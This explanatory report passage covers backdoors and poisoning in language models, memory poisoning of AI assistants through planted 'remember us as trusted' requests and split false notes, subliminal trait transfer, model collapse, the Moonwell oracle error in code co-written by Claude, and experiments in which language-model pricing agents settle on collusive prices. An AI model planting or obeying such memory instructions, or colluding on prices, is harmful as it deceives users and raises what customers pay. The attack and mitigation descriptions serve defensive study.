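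Boisvert and colleagues also fine-tuned backdoored models on thousands of clean examples, and the attacks still worked more than 90% of the time. The danger is smaller than this suggests, because those models had been trained on data with a poison rate of 25% or 50%, far more than a careful attacker would risk. Better evidence comes from *Thought-Transfer* (2026), in which an attack on a reasoning model survived further training on a clean dataset as large as the poisoned one.

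In all of these experiments, researchers poisoned open models on test systems. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters on poisoned records, and used no live systems or real customer data. Their attack required a tool that could send data to any address.

A backdoor has to produce some action to do harm, so Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run. This defence doesn't depend on finding the trigger. If a payment program accepts only bank accounts that a person has registered, an agent with a backdoor can't send money to a new one, even if it has read the trigger phrase. But the agent could still approve an inflated invoice from a registered supplier, or choose the more expensive of two registered suppliers.

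### Memory poisoning

An attacker who poisons pretraining data must wait for someone to train a model on it and hope that a suitable company uses the model, while poisoned memory can take effect the same day. Many assistants now save facts and preferences between conversations, and agents keep notes on suppliers, customers and past tasks. If a false note gets into memory, the agent may treat it as something its user wanted.

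Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were already trying to plant instructions in AI assistants' memory as a form of advertising. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asked for a summary, but it also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Microsoft's researchers checked links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including one company that sold security products. A financial blog's request told assistants to remember it as the best source on cryptocurrency.

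All 31 were real businesses, not criminal groups. Many may have seen the practice as a new form of search-engine optimisation, which is roughly how free tools for creating the buttons advertised it. It still fits the definition of memory poisoning, because a visitor who asked for a summary also got a lasting bias in the assistant's memory.

Microsoft counted only attempts, not how many succeeded. It said their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviour in its own assistant, Copilot. Its examples of serious harm are hypothetical, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider because of a biased recommendation. Microsoft also sells security software, and its report explains how to use that software to find the links. Even so, the 50 requests are direct evidence that businesses will try to influence what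 an assistant buys or recommends.

A false note can do more damage than a false statement in a single conversation because the agent may use it repeatedly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent saves the note. It then makes 200 purchases in a year, consults the note for 20% of them, and follows it half the time. The expected number of affected purchases is

0.5 × 200 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10.

If the note affects ten $2,000 orders a year and the favoured supplier charges 5% more, the operator loses $1,000 a year. Few companies would investigate a loss that small, and every order would look valid. Across 10,000 customers, the same note would cost $10 million a year.

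One defence is to inspect each note before the agent saves it. *MemPoison* (July 2026), a set of tests covering several model families and types of memory, found that such checks are much less effective against attacks other than a single, openly false entry. Some attacks spread the false content over several notes. For example, an attacker might plant one note that a supplier now bills through a sister company, and another that the sister company's invoices don't need a purchase order. Either could be true, so a program that checks notes one at a time is unlikely to reject them. Other attacks use notes that have no effect until a certain situation arises, much like a backdoor.

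Poisoned memory is easier to repair than a poisoned model. A user can read the saved notes and delete the suspicious ones, as Microsoft recommends. An operator could also make the agent record where each note came from, and prevent notes from web pages or emails from influencing payments. Poison in a model's parameters isn't stored as separate entries that someone can read and delete, and removing it may require retraining the model.

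### Has anyone lost money?

Nobody has publicly traced a commercial loss to poisoned training data. The experiments all took place on test systems, and Microsoft's report on poisoned memory doesn't identify a loss either.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an investigator would have to notice that a particular phrase had caused a wrong payment and then find that phrase in training data that the operator usually can't see. Otherwise, the company would probably record the payment as an ordinary mistake by the agent. A backdoor used only once or twice might never be found.

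Another, more comforting explanation is that criminals have easier ways to cheat an accounts department. They can forge an invoice, or hide instructions in an email that an agent will read. Both are faster than poisoning a model and let the criminal choose the victim. Poisoning becomes more attractive if companies get better at blocking these simpler attacks, or if many companies use agents built from the same model, so that one backdoor reaches them all.

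### Traits that models pass on by accident

Training data can also carry faults that nobody planted. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data seemingly unrelated to that trait. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The same process could pass on misaligned behaviour. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in 2026.

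The data contains no mentions of owls, so filtering for them doesn't help. The signal apparently lies in slight differences in which numbers the teacher produces. The effect occurs only if teacher and student start from the same base model, which suggests that the signal is specific to that model. A company that fine-tunes a small invoice agent on the output of an unrelated large model should therefore be safe from this effect, though not from ordinary errors in the output. As Nature Asia noted in its summary, the traits in the study were simple, such as favourite animals, and researchers don't yet know how more complex traits would pass between models.

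Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its original parameters and training a small add-on. In their tests with open models, traits passed on best with medium-sized add-ons and not at all when the researchers trained every parameter. The trait also depended on the instructions at the top of the prompt. One model named wolves 9% of the time before it was trained to like them. After training, it named them 50% of the time with the instructions used in training, but only 13% without them.

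This is mixed news for businesses. LoRA is popular because it is cheap, so a company adapting a model to its own invoices may well use it. The company would probably also keep the same instructions in training and in daily use, and the trait appeared most strongly when the instructions matched. As with the name Michael in Clarke and colleagues' result, something in the prompt switched the behaviour on. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, whose fine-tuning method isn't public, so it is hard to know whether Nief and colleagues' explanation covers them.

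An inherited habit of rounding in the customer's favour would be a more realistic worry for an operator than an inherited preference for owls, but nobody has shown that subliminal learning can transmit such a habit. If it can, every agent trained on the same teacher's output could share the habit, making it a common-mode error.

### Model collapse

Models can also degrade when they train on other models' output. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported that over successive rounds of this training, models gradually lose information about rare events and produce a narrower range of results, which they called model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the finding and the theory that followed.

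For example, suppose one invoice in 1,000 is an unusual type, such as a credit note in a foreign currency. A company trains a model on 1,000 invoices, uses it to generate 1,000 artificial ones, trains the next model only on those, and so on. Even if each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, the first artificial batch has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing no unusual invoices. Once the type has disappeared, no later model can learn it. If the process continues long enough, the type has a 99.9% chance of disappearing. Average accuracy would hardly change, because 999 invoices in 1,000 are of other types.

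Much of the later research examines what happens when developers keep some real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, for a simple statistical model, collapse is unavoidable when artificial data completely replace real data, but finds that it can be avoided by keeping even 1% real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that a high enough proportion of real data keeps models stable. In the billing example, the company could add the original 1,000 invoices to every training set, and the unusual type would never disappear.

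*Context Collapse*, however, describes a proof that as little as 0.1% artificial data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is consistent with the finding about 1% real data, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites work in which keeping the original data slowed collapse but didn't always prevent it. It also notes that models from different developers can contaminate one another, because their output ends up on the same web they all train on.

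It is uncertain whether any of this has affected commercial models. *Dream machine* (2026), a work on AI and the creative economy, described the published evidence on recent models as mixed in mid-2026 and noted that most companies don't disclose how they filter out artificial text. The models have continued to improve quickly, which is hard to reconcile with a severe collapse, but better average scores could hide a gradual loss of rare cases.

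*SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the known remedies assume the developer controls the training process, knows which model produced the data, or has correct answers to check the data against. A developer who collects text from the web often has none of these. A finance department is better placed because it can compare an agent's invoice records with bank payments before anyone trains a new model on them. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reports that checking artificial data well enough can reduce collapse. The department would still need to keep its rare invoices, because checking can't restore missing records.

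## A wrong price in a lending market: Moonwell, February 2026

In February 2026, a faulty update gave Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, a false price for one of its assets. The error was accidental, unlike deliberate data poisoning, but trading programs exploited it almost immediately. A developer had prepared the update with help from Claude Opus 4.6, so the loss also started an argument about AI-written code.

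### How the loans work

Moonwell's users deposit cryptocurrency in shared pools, and a program on a blockchain lends it to other users. The program can't check anyone's income or take a defaulter to court, so borrowers must first deposit collateral worth more than the loan. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral worth slightly more than the repayment, which is called a liquidation. The extra collateral is a reward for protecting the depositors' money. Liquidation bots compete to collect it, and they are usually simple programs, not language models.

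If the collateral runs out before the loan is repaid, the remainder is bad debt. The borrower has little reason to repay it, so depositors lose money unless somebody covers the shortfall.

The lending program values collateral using a price oracle, a data feed that supplies asset prices to automated financial contracts. CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026) pointed out that a program with a wrong price still runs exactly as coded.

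### The missing multiplication

The asset was cbETH, a token from the exchange Coinbase that represents ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, together with the rewards it has earned. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. Its dollar price was therefore

1.12 ether per cbETH × about $1,964 per ether ≈ $2,200.

Moonwell's update left out the second factor. The oracle supplied only the ratio, 1.12, which was the correct price in ether. The lending program treated it as $1.12, which was 99.95% too low. According to many news reports, a similar confusion of units may have caused Lobstar Wilde's transfer.

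Suppose a borrower had deposited 10 cbETH and borrowed $11,000 in USDC, a token that tracks the dollar. Assume also that Moonwell allowed debts of up to 80% of the collateral's value and gave liquidators a 10% reward.

| | Correct price | Wrong price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of 10 cbETH | $22,000 | $11.20 |
| Largest debt allowed | $17,600 | $8.96 |
| Actual debt | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Open to liquidation | No | Yes |

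A bot could repay $10.18 ($11.20/1.1) and take all 10 cbETH, leaving the borrower with no collateral and a debt of $10,989.82. If the borrower kept the $11,000 loan and never repaid the remaining debt, they would be $11,000 worse off, because they had lost $22,000 of collateral. The depositors would lose $10,989.82, and the bot would gain the sum of the two losses, $21,989.82.

According to CoinDesk, bots seized 1,096.317 cbETH, worth $2.44 million. Under the terms assumed here, they would have repaid only about $1,100 of debt to get it.

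### Four minutes and five days

The fullest account is Rekt's anonymous article *Moonwell*. The change was a routine upgrade meant to let Moonwell keep some of the profit that others make when a price update allows a liquidation. Holders of Moonwell's token vote on changes to the service, and 99.1% of the votes favoured this one. It took effect at 18:01 UTC on 15 February, and the bots began liquidating in the same block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain adds in one step.

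Four minutes later Anthias Labs, Moonwell's risk manager, noticed the price and cut the borrowing cap to 0.01, effectively zero. This stopped new loans, but the bots could still liquidate existing ones. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reported that correcting the price required five days of voting and waiting, which nobody could bypass. Even a correction proposed immediately could not have taken effect until about 20 February.

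The delay protects users by giving them time to examine a change and withdraw their money before it takes effect. An attempted takeover of Moonwell soon showed why this matters, using about $1,800 worth of votes to threaten $1 million in funds, according to The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack*. An emergency power to halt liquidations, much as stock exchanges halt trading, would have been less dangerous than a power to change prices at will.

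### Bots and over-borrowers

The liquidation bots operated normally. They can't easily distinguish a crash from a faulty price feed, and a bot that waits to check will lose the reward to a faster one. Moonwell needs them to act quickly because slow liquidations in a real crash would also leave bad debt.

A smaller group of users exploited the error in the other direction, depositing a little collateral and borrowing cbETH at the false price. With the same 80% limit, a $100 deposit would have supported a debt of $80, or about 71 cbETH, which was actually worth $157,000. Unlike a liquidation, which can make sense at a correct price, such a loan made sense only because the price was wrong. Some of these borrowers may have used bots too, so the important difference between them and the liquidators is what they did, not whether they automated it.

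Rekt breaks down the $1,779,045 of bad debt by the asset owed: $1,033,393 in cbETH, $478,998 in a form of ether, $232,584 in USDC, and the rest in eight other assets. Ordinary liquidations probably didn't cause the cbETH debt, because a fall in the reported price of cbETH makes a debt in cbETH look smaller and safer. If over-borrowers caused all of the cbETH debt, they caused 58% of the total and would have needed only around $660 of collateral to take about 470 cbETH. The borrowing cap was therefore more useful than it seems, though it didn't help people who already had loans.

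### Claude's part in the error

The security auditor Krum Pashov pointed out that the code's public record named Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. Critics called the update "vibe-coded", meaning a developer had relied on AI to write it without enough care. The OECD incident database entry *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) attributes the loss to faulty code that Claude co-wrote. The entry is AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

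Rekt says Claude made the error, but its list of Claude's edits doesn't include the faulty setting for cbETH. Claude fixed the handling of a number type, avoided setting up the same oracle twice and removed an unused line. It also added a test that the price was greater than zero, which the wrong price of $1.12 passed. Claude evidently failed to notice the mistake, but it isn't clear that Claude introduced it.

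GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, also missed the error, though it reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers and the voters then approved the update. These four checks (Claude, Copilot, the reviewers and the voters) probably weren't independent, because anyone reading the code would see a valid feed with a plausible name, and the fault becomes obvious only when someone looks at the price it produces. If the checks had been independent and each had an even chance of catching the error, all four would have missed it only 6% of the time.

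Pashov later softened the criticism and said that experienced developers could have made the same mistake, as *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* noted on the blog Web3 Is Going Just Great. Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy was also sceptical of blaming Claude. He gave Claude the same code and asked which oracle address was wrong and why. That prompt revealed that there was an error, so even a correct answer would be weak evidence of whether Claude would catch one in a routine review.

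The better argument against AI-written code is that the people checking it may miss its errors. Patrick Collins of the security company Cyfrin said that AI is very good at convincing developers that their code is good. Protos reported that the contributor's profile showed more than 1,000 saved changes in the past week, about six an hour around the clock. Nobody can review that many changes carefully, although many may have been trivial, and the total doesn't show how much attention the Moonwell change received. A single incident can't show whether AI-assisted teams make more pricing errors than others, and Moonwell had already had two costly oracle failures with no reported link to AI.

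### The missing sanity check

Both failures happened in late 2025. During a market crash on 10 October, Moonwell's oracle prices for several tokens fell well below the prices on exchanges. According to a proposal on Goverland, a site for such votes, traders borrowed the undervalued tokens and sold them elsewhere for more, which left $1.7 million of bad debt. On 4 November the oracle valued one wrsETH, a token normally worth about one ether, at 1.65 million ether. An attacker began borrowing against it within 30 seconds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*.

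A crude sanity check would have caught the errors of November and February. Before an update takes effect, a program could compare each new price with the old one and reject the update if

|new price/old price − 1| > 0.05.

For cbETH the left side was 0.9995. Ohtamaa similarly argued that automated tests normally catch errors like this, whether a person or an AI writes the code, but that Moonwell's tests didn't check whether prices were sensible. Claude could have written such a test if someone had asked.

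The November error arose in a working feed, so catching it required a check that runs all the time, which is harder to design. In October, for example, prices really were falling, and a program that rejected every large fall would also have blocked the liquidations that protect depositors.

A safeguard can also produce a wrong price. Aave, another lending service, limits how fast the exchange rate for a token called wstETH can rise. On 10 March 2026, an automated program called a Risk Agent, which may not involve a language model, updated the limit's reference date. It couldn't raise the reference rate to match, because Aave's contract allowed an increase of only 3% every three days. The resulting limit was 1.1939 ether per token, below the market rate of about 1.228.

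The Block reported in *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) that a price error of only 2.85% caused about $26 million of liquidations across 34 accounts. The borrowers were using a mode that allows loans close to the value of the collateral. If the limit is 95% and a borrower's debt is 93% of the collateral's value, a 2.85% fall in the collateral's price raises the debt to 95.7%, above the limit.

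On Aave, the liquidators gained about 499 ether, less than 4% of the collateral they took, because they had to repay debt worth nearly as much as that collateral. The protocol had no bad debt. Bots seized about ten times as much collateral on Aave as on Moonwell but made a much smaller profit, so the amount liquidated is a poor measure of the loss.

LlamaRisk, a group that helps Aave manage risk, argued in its *Post-Mortem* that a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the problem before the agent's first update went out. LlamaRisk was asking for the power to co-sign such updates, so it had an interest in finding the existing checks inadequate, but the trial run it describes is a simple precaution.

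### What happened to the users

Within days, Moonwell's team proposed compensating about 181 borrowers for losses it put at $2.68 million, an average of nearly $15,000 each. Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) reports that the borrowers would share about $310,000 at first, less than 12% of the total. The rest would come from Moonwell's future income over up to 12 months, so full repayment depended on Moonwell staying in business.

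The plan covered liquidations up to 18 February and valued cbETH at $2,200. At that price, $2.68 million is about 1,220 cbETH, which suggests bots seized about 120 more after the first count. The plan calculated each loss as the value of the seized collateral minus the debt bots had repaid. In the 10 cbETH example, this comes to $21,990, although the borrower still has the borrowed $11,000. The $2.68 million therefore overlaps with the $1.78 million of bad debt, and adding the two would overstate the damage.

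Voters evidently approved some version of the plan, because a third round of payments was announced in August, with 147 ether distributed, according to a Crypto Briefing headline listed by FXEmpire. The ether was worth roughly $370,000 at late-August prices, but it is unclear from the headline whether 147 ether was the amount for that round or the total so far.

Later that month an attacker took about $8.7 million from Moonwell by a different method. Harrison (2026) reported in *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year* that the attacker spent $7 million to drive up the price of MAMO, a thinly traded token, and then borrowed more valuable assets against it. Selling the MAMO cost the attacker an estimated $3.8 million, leaving a profit of about $4.9 million. The sanity check for February's error might not have stopped this attack, because MAMO really was trading at the inflated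 price. Moonwell responded by cutting its borrowing caps to one wei, the smallest unit, according to The Block's *Moonwell investigates lending market issue on Base* (2026).

Some depositors still couldn't withdraw their money in November, although their accounts showed the full balance. Basis Desk's *Moonwell cbBTC Suppliers Request Bad-Debt Remediation Plan* (2026), an AI-generated news report, describes $4.29 million of bad debt that the August attack left in a pool of cbBTC, a token that represents bitcoin. Cash and sound loans backed only about 22% of deposits. Sharing these equally would eventually give everyone about 22 cents on the dollar, but automated scripts withdrew any repayment as soon as it arrived, so people who withdrew by hand got almost nothing.

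### Other wrong prices in 2026

Two other lending services had oracle failures in September. On 4 September a feed from the oracle provider Pragma briefly gave Vesu incorrect prices, and bots liquidated 47 loans with about $3 million of collateral, according to Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026). Vesu said its own contracts had worked as intended.

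The failure at Nostra was an attack. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) describes how someone set up a small market with a false price for Nostra's own token, and that price apparently entered the oracle's calculations. The oracle blended it with a genuine price and valued the token at about 8,306 times its real price. One account borrowed roughly $3.5 million against tokens that, by one estimate, were worth $421. If the oracle took a simple average of two prices, the false one must have been about 16,600 times the genuine one. Taking the median of three prices, two of them genuine, would have excluded the false price.

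| Incident | Error in the price | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moonwell, November 2025 | More than a million times too high | $3.7 million of bad debt |
| Moonwell, February 2026 | About 2,000 times too low | $1.78 million of bad debt and heavy losses for borrowers |
| Aave, March 2026 | 2.85% too low | $26 million liquidated, no bad debt |
| Nostra, September 2026 | About 8,306 times too high | $3.5 million borrowed |

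In tests, AI agents can now find and exploit some vulnerabilities of this kind. The Block described 2026's wave of attacks on such services as "seemingly driven" by advances in AI, but gave no measurement to support this.

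## Experiments with language models that set prices

In simulated markets, language models told only to maximise profit have repeatedly settled on supracompetitive prices, which are higher than competing sellers would reach if each acted independently. When pricing programs reach such prices, with or without an agreement between their owners, it is called algorithmic collusion. This can happen even when every feed is accurate and every program follows its instructions. A price that is 20% too high is also harder to recognise than Moonwell's false price, which came from a faulty feed and was obviously wrong.

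*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) notes that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing. These systems are too new to have produced much public data, so almost everything researchers know about language models as sellers comes from experiments.

### The standard test market

Most of the experiments use the same simulated market. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products and set their prices at the same moment, round after round. A formula called logit demand then determines how much each one sells:

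q_i = β × exp((a_i − p_i/α)/μ) / [Σ exp((a_j − p_j/α)/μ) + exp(a_0/μ)],

where the sum runs over every seller j.

| Symbol | Meaning | Usual value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| q_i | Units that seller i sells in the round | |
| p_i | Seller i's price | |
| a_i | Quality of seller i's product | 2 |
| a_0 | Appeal of buying nothing | 0 |
| μ | How different the products seem to customers | 0.25 |
| α | Scale of the currency | 1, 3.2 or 10 |
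| β | Size of the market | 100 |

Each unit costs the seller 1 to supply. Changing α only rescales the currency, so all prices and profits below are for α = 1.

The competitive benchmark is the price at which neither seller could earn more by changing its own price alone. If s is one seller's share of the market (its sales divided by β), this price satisfies

p = 1 + μ/(1 − s),

which gives 1.473. Each seller then sells about 47 units and earns 22.29 a round. The monopoly benchmark is the price that a single owner of both products would charge. Such an owner doesn't mind if a customer switches from one product to the other, so the condition becomes p = 1 + μ/(1 − 2s). The price is 1.925, and each product earns 33.75.

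Two separate sellers would both be better off charging 1.925, but each has an incentive to undercut the other. If one cuts its price to about 1.66 while the other still charges 1.925, the first seller's profit for that round rises to about 41 and the second's falls to about 20.

Researchers often report results as a profit index:

Δ = (profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit).

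It is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at the monopoly benchmark. For an example, take the baseline market of Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, which the later experiments copied. If both sellers charge 1.80, each sells 40.8 units and earns 32.66, so

Δ = (32.66 − 22.29)/(33.75 − 22.29) = 0.90.

Some papers use prices instead of profits in the same formula, which gives 0.72 for this outcome. Others report the same outcome as a price 22% above the competitive level.

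### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a much simpler technique than a language model. A Q-learning seller keeps a table of how valuable it expects each price to be in each situation, and the situation here is the pair of prices from the previous round. After every round it corrects one entry:

new value = (1 − λ) × old value + λ × (profit + δ × best value available next round).

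The learning rate λ determines how quickly the seller revises its estimates. The discount factor δ determines how much the seller values future profit, so at δ = 0.95 a dollar of profit next round counts for 95 cents now. The seller usually picks the price with the highest estimated value, but it sometimes tries one at random.

Calvano and colleagues found that such programs consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one seller cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time, and then the sellers gradually returned to high prices. The result held with unequal costs or demand, different numbers of sellers and several kinds of uncertainty.

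These programs learn too slowly for most shops to use. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, trained some by the same method and stopped only when a program's preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need about 274 years for that last stage. Language models need no such training. In an early experiment from 2024, Lin, Ojha and colleagues had them compete in several products at once, and the models divided the market so that each seller dominated particular products.

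### One sentence in the prompt

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment in the winter of 2023–24 and had added newer models by the August 2026 version of their paper. They first tested five models in a market with no competitor, because a model that can't price well alone isn't useful for studying competition. Only GPT-4 found the best price in all three of its runs.

Pairs of GPT-4 agents then competed for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received its cost, the last 100 rounds of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It wasn't given the demand formula or told that its competitor was a program. The agents could signal to each other only through their prices.

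Fish and colleagues told every agent to explore different strategies and to treat long-run profit as its top priority. They varied only the instructions that followed. In the profit prompt, they told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the undercutting prompt, they allowed risky experiments and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

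Each prompt had 21 runs, and both produced supracompetitive prices over the last 50 rounds. The undercutting prompt led to an average price of 1.689 and an average profit of 28.62, a profit index of 0.55. The profit prompt led to significantly higher prices, some of them above the monopoly level, and to profits close to the monopoly benchmark. Fish and colleagues also asked the model whether a lower price would sell more, and its answer was yes in all 20 samples with each prompt.

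A merchant could write either sentence in good faith. Asking the model about collusion wouldn't have warned the merchant, since GPT-4's reply in ChatGPT was that it would not help a seller collude.

When one seller had the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt, both still charged supracompetitive prices, but the seller with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. Fish and colleagues also tried two other changes:

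| Sellers | Average price | Average profit | Profit index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.689 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt with a preference for earlier profit | 1.685 | 28.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.19 | 0.43 |

The preference for earlier profit made almost no difference, although impatience should make high prices harder to sustain. But a mild preference shouldn't matter much even to a perfectly rational seller. Suppose a seller expects that a single price cut would end high prices for good. It should resist the temptation if

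δ ≥ (41.2 − 33.75)/(41.2 − 22.3) ≈ 0.39,

where the numerator is the one-round gain from cutting and the denominator is the fall in profit once competition returns. A seller would have to value next round's dollar at less than 39 cents before the cut became worthwhile, and the prompt said only that sooner was better.

Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship, in February 2026. It charged high prices but earned less from them than it could have. If both sellers had charged 1.79 in every round, the index would have been 0.89. In some runs the two prices were probably far apart, or above the monopoly level.

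### Price wars

To find out why GPT-4 kept its prices up, Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war. In 221 of those, the agent was trying to avoid one, and 60% of the 221 came from agents given the profit prompt.

That is a correlation in a very small part of the text, so the researchers tested for cause and effect with a method they call implantation. They returned a finished run to an early round, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and had it choose a price again. Across 3,024 trials, the price averaged 0.039 higher than in the original run. Implanting sentences about undercutting the competitor, with the same erasure, lowered the price by 0.038. The erasure alone can't explain both changes, because they went in opposite directions.

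The sentences therefore raise prices only slightly, by 0.039, which is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Fish and colleagues call concern about price wars a contributing factor. This concern raised prices by 0.058 with the undercutting prompt but by only 0.020 with the profit prompt, perhaps because agents given the profit prompt were already cautious.

### Auctions

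The same thing can happen when agents buy. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same amount, v, to both. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid. When bidders compete in this kind of auction, both bid v or a cent less and make almost no profit.

Agents whose prompt mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments often bid far below the item's value, v, and each made an average profit of 0.115v a round. Together they kept 23% of the item's value at the auctioneer's expense. Agents whose prompt mentioned that higher bids win more often bid almost the full value and made 0.006v each.

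### Unequal sellers and extra sellers

Real competitors rarely use the same model with the same instructions and data. Keppo and colleagues tested whether prices stay high when sellers differ in these ways, using a 32-billion-parameter open model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They ran each setting ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds each time. A run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds.

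| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both patient (δ = 0.95) | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted (δ = 0) | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
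| Language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |

Differences in patience and data between paired agents lowered prices, while a difference in model size only made the pair slower to settle on prices. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning agent stopped prices from settling. Keppo and colleagues conclude that this mix disrupts collusion entirely, but customers of the mixed pair that kept learning still paid about as much as customers of the pair with unequal data.

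They also added sellers, and measured every result against the two-seller competitive price of 1.47. By that standard three sellers charged 36% too much, four charged 11% too much and five only 3%. But the competitive price itself falls as sellers join the market. Solving the benchmark conditions again for each number of sellers gives a different picture:

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price index |
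| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

Five sellers therefore still charged about 15% more than the competitive price, even though 1.51 is the average of only the lowest price at the end of each run. Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price of 2.00. That may be luck, because sellers might also settle on such a round number without working anything out.

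Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, in five runs each. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, 57% above the competitive price. This is so far above the monopoly price that customers leave, and if both sellers charge it, each earns 23.9, a profit index of only 0.14. With one patient and one short-sighted seller, the price fell to 2.00, which was better for customers and probably for the sellers too.

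The short-sighted pair instead priced too low. They charged about 1.05, close to the product's cost, when either could have more than tripled its profit by raising its own price to 1.33. An instruction to avoid collusion similarly lowered patient sellers' price from 2.31 to 1.04, which would have cost an operator nearly all of its profit.

### What the seller can see

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, kept the model the same and changed the information it received. Most of their tests used Gemini 3 Flash. They used the logit market and a harsher one with identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Each unit costs 0.10 and customers pay up to 0.36. Competition between two sellers should keep the price between 0.10 and about 0.13, and most of the ordinary learning programs they tested eventually ended up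 in that range.

Two language models kept prices high even in this market when they used the setup of Fish and colleagues, which shows each agent a full record of both sellers' prices. Customers got only 15% of the value created by trade, which implies an average selling price of about 0.32. In another setup, the agent saw only a summary of its own results at each price. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it chose the probabilities that a program then used to draw prices. With two such agents, customers got 95% of the value, which implies an average selling price of about 0.11.

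To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed one feature at a time in the logit market and ran each version five times. Having the agents choose probabilities instead of a single price made no difference. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the price index, and so did replacing the full record with a summary. The agents discussed the rival in 96% to 99% of their notes when they had the full record with the rival's prices, compared with 3% to 6% when they had only a summary without those prices.

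Hiding prices isn't a reliable remedy, however. In one market, an agent with the full record competed against one that had only summaries and couldn't see its rival's prices. The first kept returning to a high price, the second learned from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much, and the selling price averaged 0.26. Adding sellers isn't a reliable remedy either. Three agents with full records ended at 0.26, while four reached the ceiling of 0.36 by round 74 and stayed there. Each of these markets had only one run, so the results show what can happen but not how often.

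Companies may adopt such agents even if the agents don't raise prices. The agent that worked from summaries took 71% to 72% of the profits against four ordinary learning programs, mostly by undercutting them before they had learned to respond.

### A warning, a penalty and a newcomer

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, first repeated Fish and colleagues' main experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker version of the same effect. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit prompt and 29% with the undercutting prompt.

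Garra then tried three remedies, with seven runs for each prompt:

| Remedy | Price, profit prompt | Price, undercutting prompt | Competitive price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Deductions for overcharging | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

The deductions imitate the damages that a cartel might have to pay. In each round a simulated regulator compares the average price with the competitive price and calculates a probability of detection, φ. It also keeps a running total, X, of how much each seller has overcharged. The agent then sees a profit of

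π − φX

instead of π. Garra didn't tell the agents about the regulator, and a search of their plans found no clear sign that any of them had noticed it. High prices simply paid less, and the agents moved away from them.

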